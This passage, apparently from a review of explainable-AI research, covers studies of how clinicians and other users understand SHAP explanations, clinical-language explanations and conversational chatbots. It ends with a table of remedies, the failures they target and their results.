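Models that used five familiar features were almost as accurate as models that used the five most informative ones. For the smoking data, limiting the model to five features to keep the explanation short reduced accuracy much more. Both five-feature models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for smokers and non-smokers) of about 75.5%, compared with 83.1% for a model with all 24 features.

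### Clinical explanations for doctors

Experts who know the features may still not know what a SHAP score is. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with heart specialists and other healthcare professionals, several participants found SHAP's axis labels and units unclear until someone briefly explained them. Most then called the display intuitive. They also asked for normal ranges, which would show whether a patient's value was unusual. Many liked the explanations because they matched clinical experience, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

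*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether explaining AI advice in clinical terms works better than SHAP. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They decided invented cases before and after seeing an AI system's advice, which came alone, with SHAP, or with a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice most often with the clinical explanation, and those who accepted it more often also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

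A clinical explanation relates the advice to things clinicians already use in their decisions, so it may well be easier to understand. But clinicians' acceptance of the advice doesn't show that they understood it better, because people often accept an AI's wrong answers along with its right ones, and a convincing medical argument could make that worse. To show better understanding, a study would need to include wrong advice and find that clinicians rejected more of it when given the clinical explanation.

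Trust ratings have the same weakness. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP scores for heartbeats. Eleven agreed the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The study did not test whether their trust was justified.

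### Answering follow-up questions

No fixed chart can answer every question a reader might have, so some systems let people ask further questions. A language model usually interprets the question and chooses an explanation method, which software then runs on the model being explained. This prevents the language model from making up the scores.

Xuan and colleagues found in their interviews that access to more explanations did not reliably correct misreadings. After misreading one explanation, the nine participants could consult a dashboard with several kinds of explanation and then an ordinary chatbot, but neither was a reliable remedy. Someone who believes that a SHAP score shows what to change may not ask the chatbot about that belief, and so may never learn that it is mistaken.

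The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the current explanation can answer a reader's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why the reader's conclusion doesn't follow before offering another explanation. People who practised with it recognised more than twice as many unanswerable questions as people who had only a brief note. The chatbot also helped people who saw curves instead of scores.

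This is one of the larger gains in demonstrated understanding from these remedies, but the test closely matched the training. The chatbot pointed out the limits of the scores, and people were then tested on whether they recognised those limits. The test measured how well they understood the explanation, not whether they could predict the model's output or catch its mistakes.

Participants in the preliminary study *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) scored only 47–50% on understanding the model and 32–34% on identifying its errors. The researchers plan a larger study that varies the charts, the type of assistance and the feedback separately. They consider it an open question for now whether conversation improves performance, particularly compared with other well-designed displays.

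*SimXAI* (2026) reports that adding a simple layer to a conversational system improved understanding. Participants answered questions about the data, single predictions and the effects of changing a feature. But the study compared conversational agents with each other, so it can't show whether a conversation works better than a good chart.

The table lists the main remedies and the failures they target.

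| Remedy | Failure it targets | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive framing and labels | Confusion about direction | Judged understandability | Improved |
| Context for each score | Missing knowledge of the model and subject | 22 questions; satisfaction | 1.15 more correct answers (p = 0.06); higher satisfaction |
| Exploring other values | Not knowing how effects vary | 22 questions; satisfaction | No significant gain in correct answers; higher satisfaction |
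| Template sentences | Difficulty reading heatmaps | Predicting the model; ratings | No better for prediction; mixed ratings |
| GPT-3.5 sentences | Difficulty reading heatmaps | Predicting the model; ratings | 3 points better on reviews, 2 worse on news; highest ratings |
| Narrated SHAP with context | Unfamiliar charts and terms | Ratings by seven people | Higher |
| SHAP narratives from XAIstories | Technical output | Objective understanding | Tended to improve greatly |
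| Familiar features | Unknown feature names | Ratings; forced choice | No significant gain in ratings; chosen 62% and 67% of the time |
| Clinical explanation | Scores without clinical meaning | Acceptance of advice | Higher |
| Dashboard or ordinary chatbot | Reading too much into scores | Interviews | Did not reliably correct misreadings |
| Chatbot that explains limits | Reading too much into scores | Recognising unanswerable questions | 65.7% correct, compared with 28.7% |
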